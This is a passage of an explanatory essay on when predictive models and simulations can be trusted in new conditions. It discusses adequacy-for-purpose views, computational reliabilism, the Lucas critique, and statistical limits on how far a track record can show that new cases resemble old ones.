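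The best test is to try the model on a sample of the uses it is meant for. Sometimes that is impossible or unacceptable, as when testing a model of how radioactive material spreads would mean waiting for a reactor accident. Scientists can test such a model on other materials in other places, but Parker notes that success on simple terrain is only weak evidence about a reactor surrounded by hills. She accepts that it can be hard to judge how much we can learn from a result in one setting about another. In a study of water policy in the Rhine delta, the evaluators checked their model against past water levels and asked experts whether its responses were plausible. They concluded that the model was adequate for predictions up to 2100, but did not explain why those checks were enough.

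In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) objects that this standard can work badly when one group generates the data and another uses them. Her example comes from microbiome research, but a hospital that buys a model may have the same difficulty. The vendor knows how it built the training data and the hospital knows what it needs the model for, so neither can judge the model's adequacy alone.

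### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) asks when people can trust a computer simulation with too many steps for anyone to check. Its answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In an example the paper borrows from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup of espresso is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine made it by luck.

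To decide whether a simulation is reliable, they look at four kinds of evidence:

- checks of the code, and of its results against measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek count the track record of the techniques used to build a simulation, as well as the simulation's own results, as part of its history. Engineers learn from earlier projects, for instance, which network designs work. But Durán and Formanek warn that a technique with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. They also say that a reliable process will very likely be reliable "in a similar situation", all else being equal. Their theory therefore includes the premise that the new situation is similar to earlier ones, but gives no general method for establishing this.

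Agreement between models is useful but limited evidence. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that agreed closely on when it would peak, although the share of people affected was 5–10% higher in one. The modellers started both from the same initial conditions, so the agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which is that a process can be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. Zech's pneumonia model, for instance, did much better on pooled images from two hospital systems than on images from either one alone. Saying how reliable the model is requires choosing a group of cases, which again depends on which cases count as similar.

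### Applying reliabilism to machine learning

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to learned models. He argues that reliability includes both a model's track record and how it would perform in suitable cases that have not yet occurred. He therefore also considers how well a model fits established science and whether it has survived scientific debate.

Durán's main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained to tell criminals from other people using about 1,850 identity photographs. Its AUROC was 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just a chance fit. But the network would have passed the same test if it had learned a difference in how the two sets of photographs were taken. Durán makes the more basic objection that nothing known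 about the social, economic and legal causes of crime justifies inferring from someone's face that they are a criminal.

Requiring a link to known causes could also rule out useful models. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unknown because trials have shown that they work. The philosopher Alex London proposed judging medical AI in a similar way. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) defend the comparison as a source of research strategies, but say it does not prove that the same kind of testing will work for machine learning. One reason for caution is that trial results remain useful partly because human bodies change slowly. Bacteria change faster, and an antibiotic with an excellent record can stop working once they become resistant. Many predictive models are more like the antibiotic, because the behaviour they rely on can change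 within a few years.

Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that one terrible mistake can be enough reason to withdraw trust from a model, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that trust can be conditional. If a face recognition system was reliable before mask-wearing became common, its users should suspend their trust until the masks are gone or the system can handle them. This is sensible, but it works only if someone notices the change, and a change in what a fever means is harder to notice than people wearing masks.

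Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that reliability depends on the user as well as the computer. Suppose a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, but a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead one person to reliable beliefs and another to unreliable ones. By this reasoning, new staff can make new cases different from past ones, even if the patients and the model stay the same. Schmidt and Blatt add that the required level of reliability should depend on the moral stakes, and that most users will have to rely on independent certification.

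Reliabilism also suggests that when a doctor and a model disagree, the doctor should defer to whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds that this rule does not yet settle such disagreements, noting that most experts stop short of calling the models better than human experts.

### The Lucas critique

The similarity premise can fail when policy changes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when they expect different policies. A model can therefore forecast well for years and still be wrong about the effects of a new policy.

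Consumer spending was one of his examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar if they expect the increase to last, but only 10 cents if they expect it to happen once. If three-quarters of past variation in income was lasting, a model that relates spending to income will estimate the average response as

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

The estimate remains accurate as long as the mix of lasting and temporary changes in income stays the same. If the government sends everyone a one-off payment, the model predicts that households will spend 70 cents of each dollar, but they spend 10 cents.

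The remedy is to model the causes that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use them to predict how people will respond. In the example, economists would estimate the 90 cents and the 10 cents separately. They could then predict the effect of a one-off payment even if no government had ever made one. For loan losses, the equivalent would have been to model household income directly instead of relying on unemployment.

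Critics object that such models often forecast no better than simple statistical ones. Modellers must assume which causes stay fixed and how people form expectations, and they may be wrong about both. During a lockdown, for instance, households might spend much less than 90 cents of each extra dollar of lasting income because the shops are closed.

Such models can still be useful when they forecast poorly. If policy is likely to stay the same, a forecaster can safely use the 70-cent estimate and may do better with it, but a government considering a one-off payment cannot safely use it. In Parker's terms, the two models may be adequate for different purposes.

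### Simulations and learned models

A simulation based on physical laws has a similar advantage. The equations for how air moves and how energy is conserved also apply to storms stronger than any on record, so forecasters have some reason to trust the simulation for those storms. A learned model has only the patterns in its training data, which may not hold outside that data. For instance, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could not predict them.

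Knowing how a model works can also help people anticipate its failures. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a model that recognises COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common among infected people. Developers can foresee this problem only if they know which symptoms the model uses or can connect its workings to what doctors know about the disease.

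Knowing a model's mechanism helps only if someone checks it against the new conditions. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Durán recounts that its guidance software included a module from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The module stored a velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the new rocket's velocity produced a larger number. Formal verification would have found the problem, because the limit was in the code. A learned model usually has no such explicit limit to find.

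Simulations also contain parts that modellers have tuned to past data. Hydrologists take small-scale measurements of how easily water flows through rock, but their models need values for blocks that may be kilometres wide. They often adjust these values until the model's results match observations. Some then test the model on data they had set aside. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually does poorly on this test at first and the modellers adjust it again, which turns the test data into more training data. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy".

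Tuning can also make a model's errors cancel out. Parker accepts this if the errors cancel reliably in the intended use. They may not cancel in new conditions, and no one could tell this from the past record, because the total was always right. Equations alone don't guarantee good forecasts either. D'Amour and colleagues compared two epidemic models that used the same equation but predicted very different peaks.

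Simulations therefore have the greatest advantage over learned models when their equations describe whatever is changing and their tuned parts do not depend on it. Where many examples are available, a learned model can still predict better than a simulation, as AI weather models have done even for many heat records.

### Evidence that new cases are like the old

Varied tests provide some evidence for the similarity premise, but the number of different conditions matters more than the number of predictions. Suppose a model has stayed accurate through k changes in conditions, and the next change is a random draw from the same kind. We can then be 95% confident that its chance of failing is at most

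1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If a model has coped with three changes in conditions and failed in none, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still 63%. After ten changes, the limit is 26%. ARGO beat the naive rule for flu in all six periods tested, which is a good record, but its failure rate could still be as high as 39%. Difficult tests can provide stronger evidence than these limits suggest, because a model that copes with a severe change will probably cope with milder ones of the same kind.

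Knowing the causes helps people decide which changes are of the same kind. FourCastNet could learn from strong cyclones in other oceans but not from storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, so air pressure data alone would not have shown which storms were relevant. Causal knowledge can also show that a difference is harmless, so users need not distrust a model every time its inputs change.

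A stable data source removes one way for new cases to differ from past ones. A hospital that controls its own scanner can keep the settings fixed and retest a model before replacing the machine. Google Flu Trends did not have this protection. A vendor could promise in its contract to announce changes in advance, so users would at least know when to retest the model.

Stable data do not guarantee a stable relation between inputs and outcomes, however, as banks that relied on official unemployment figures found in 2020.
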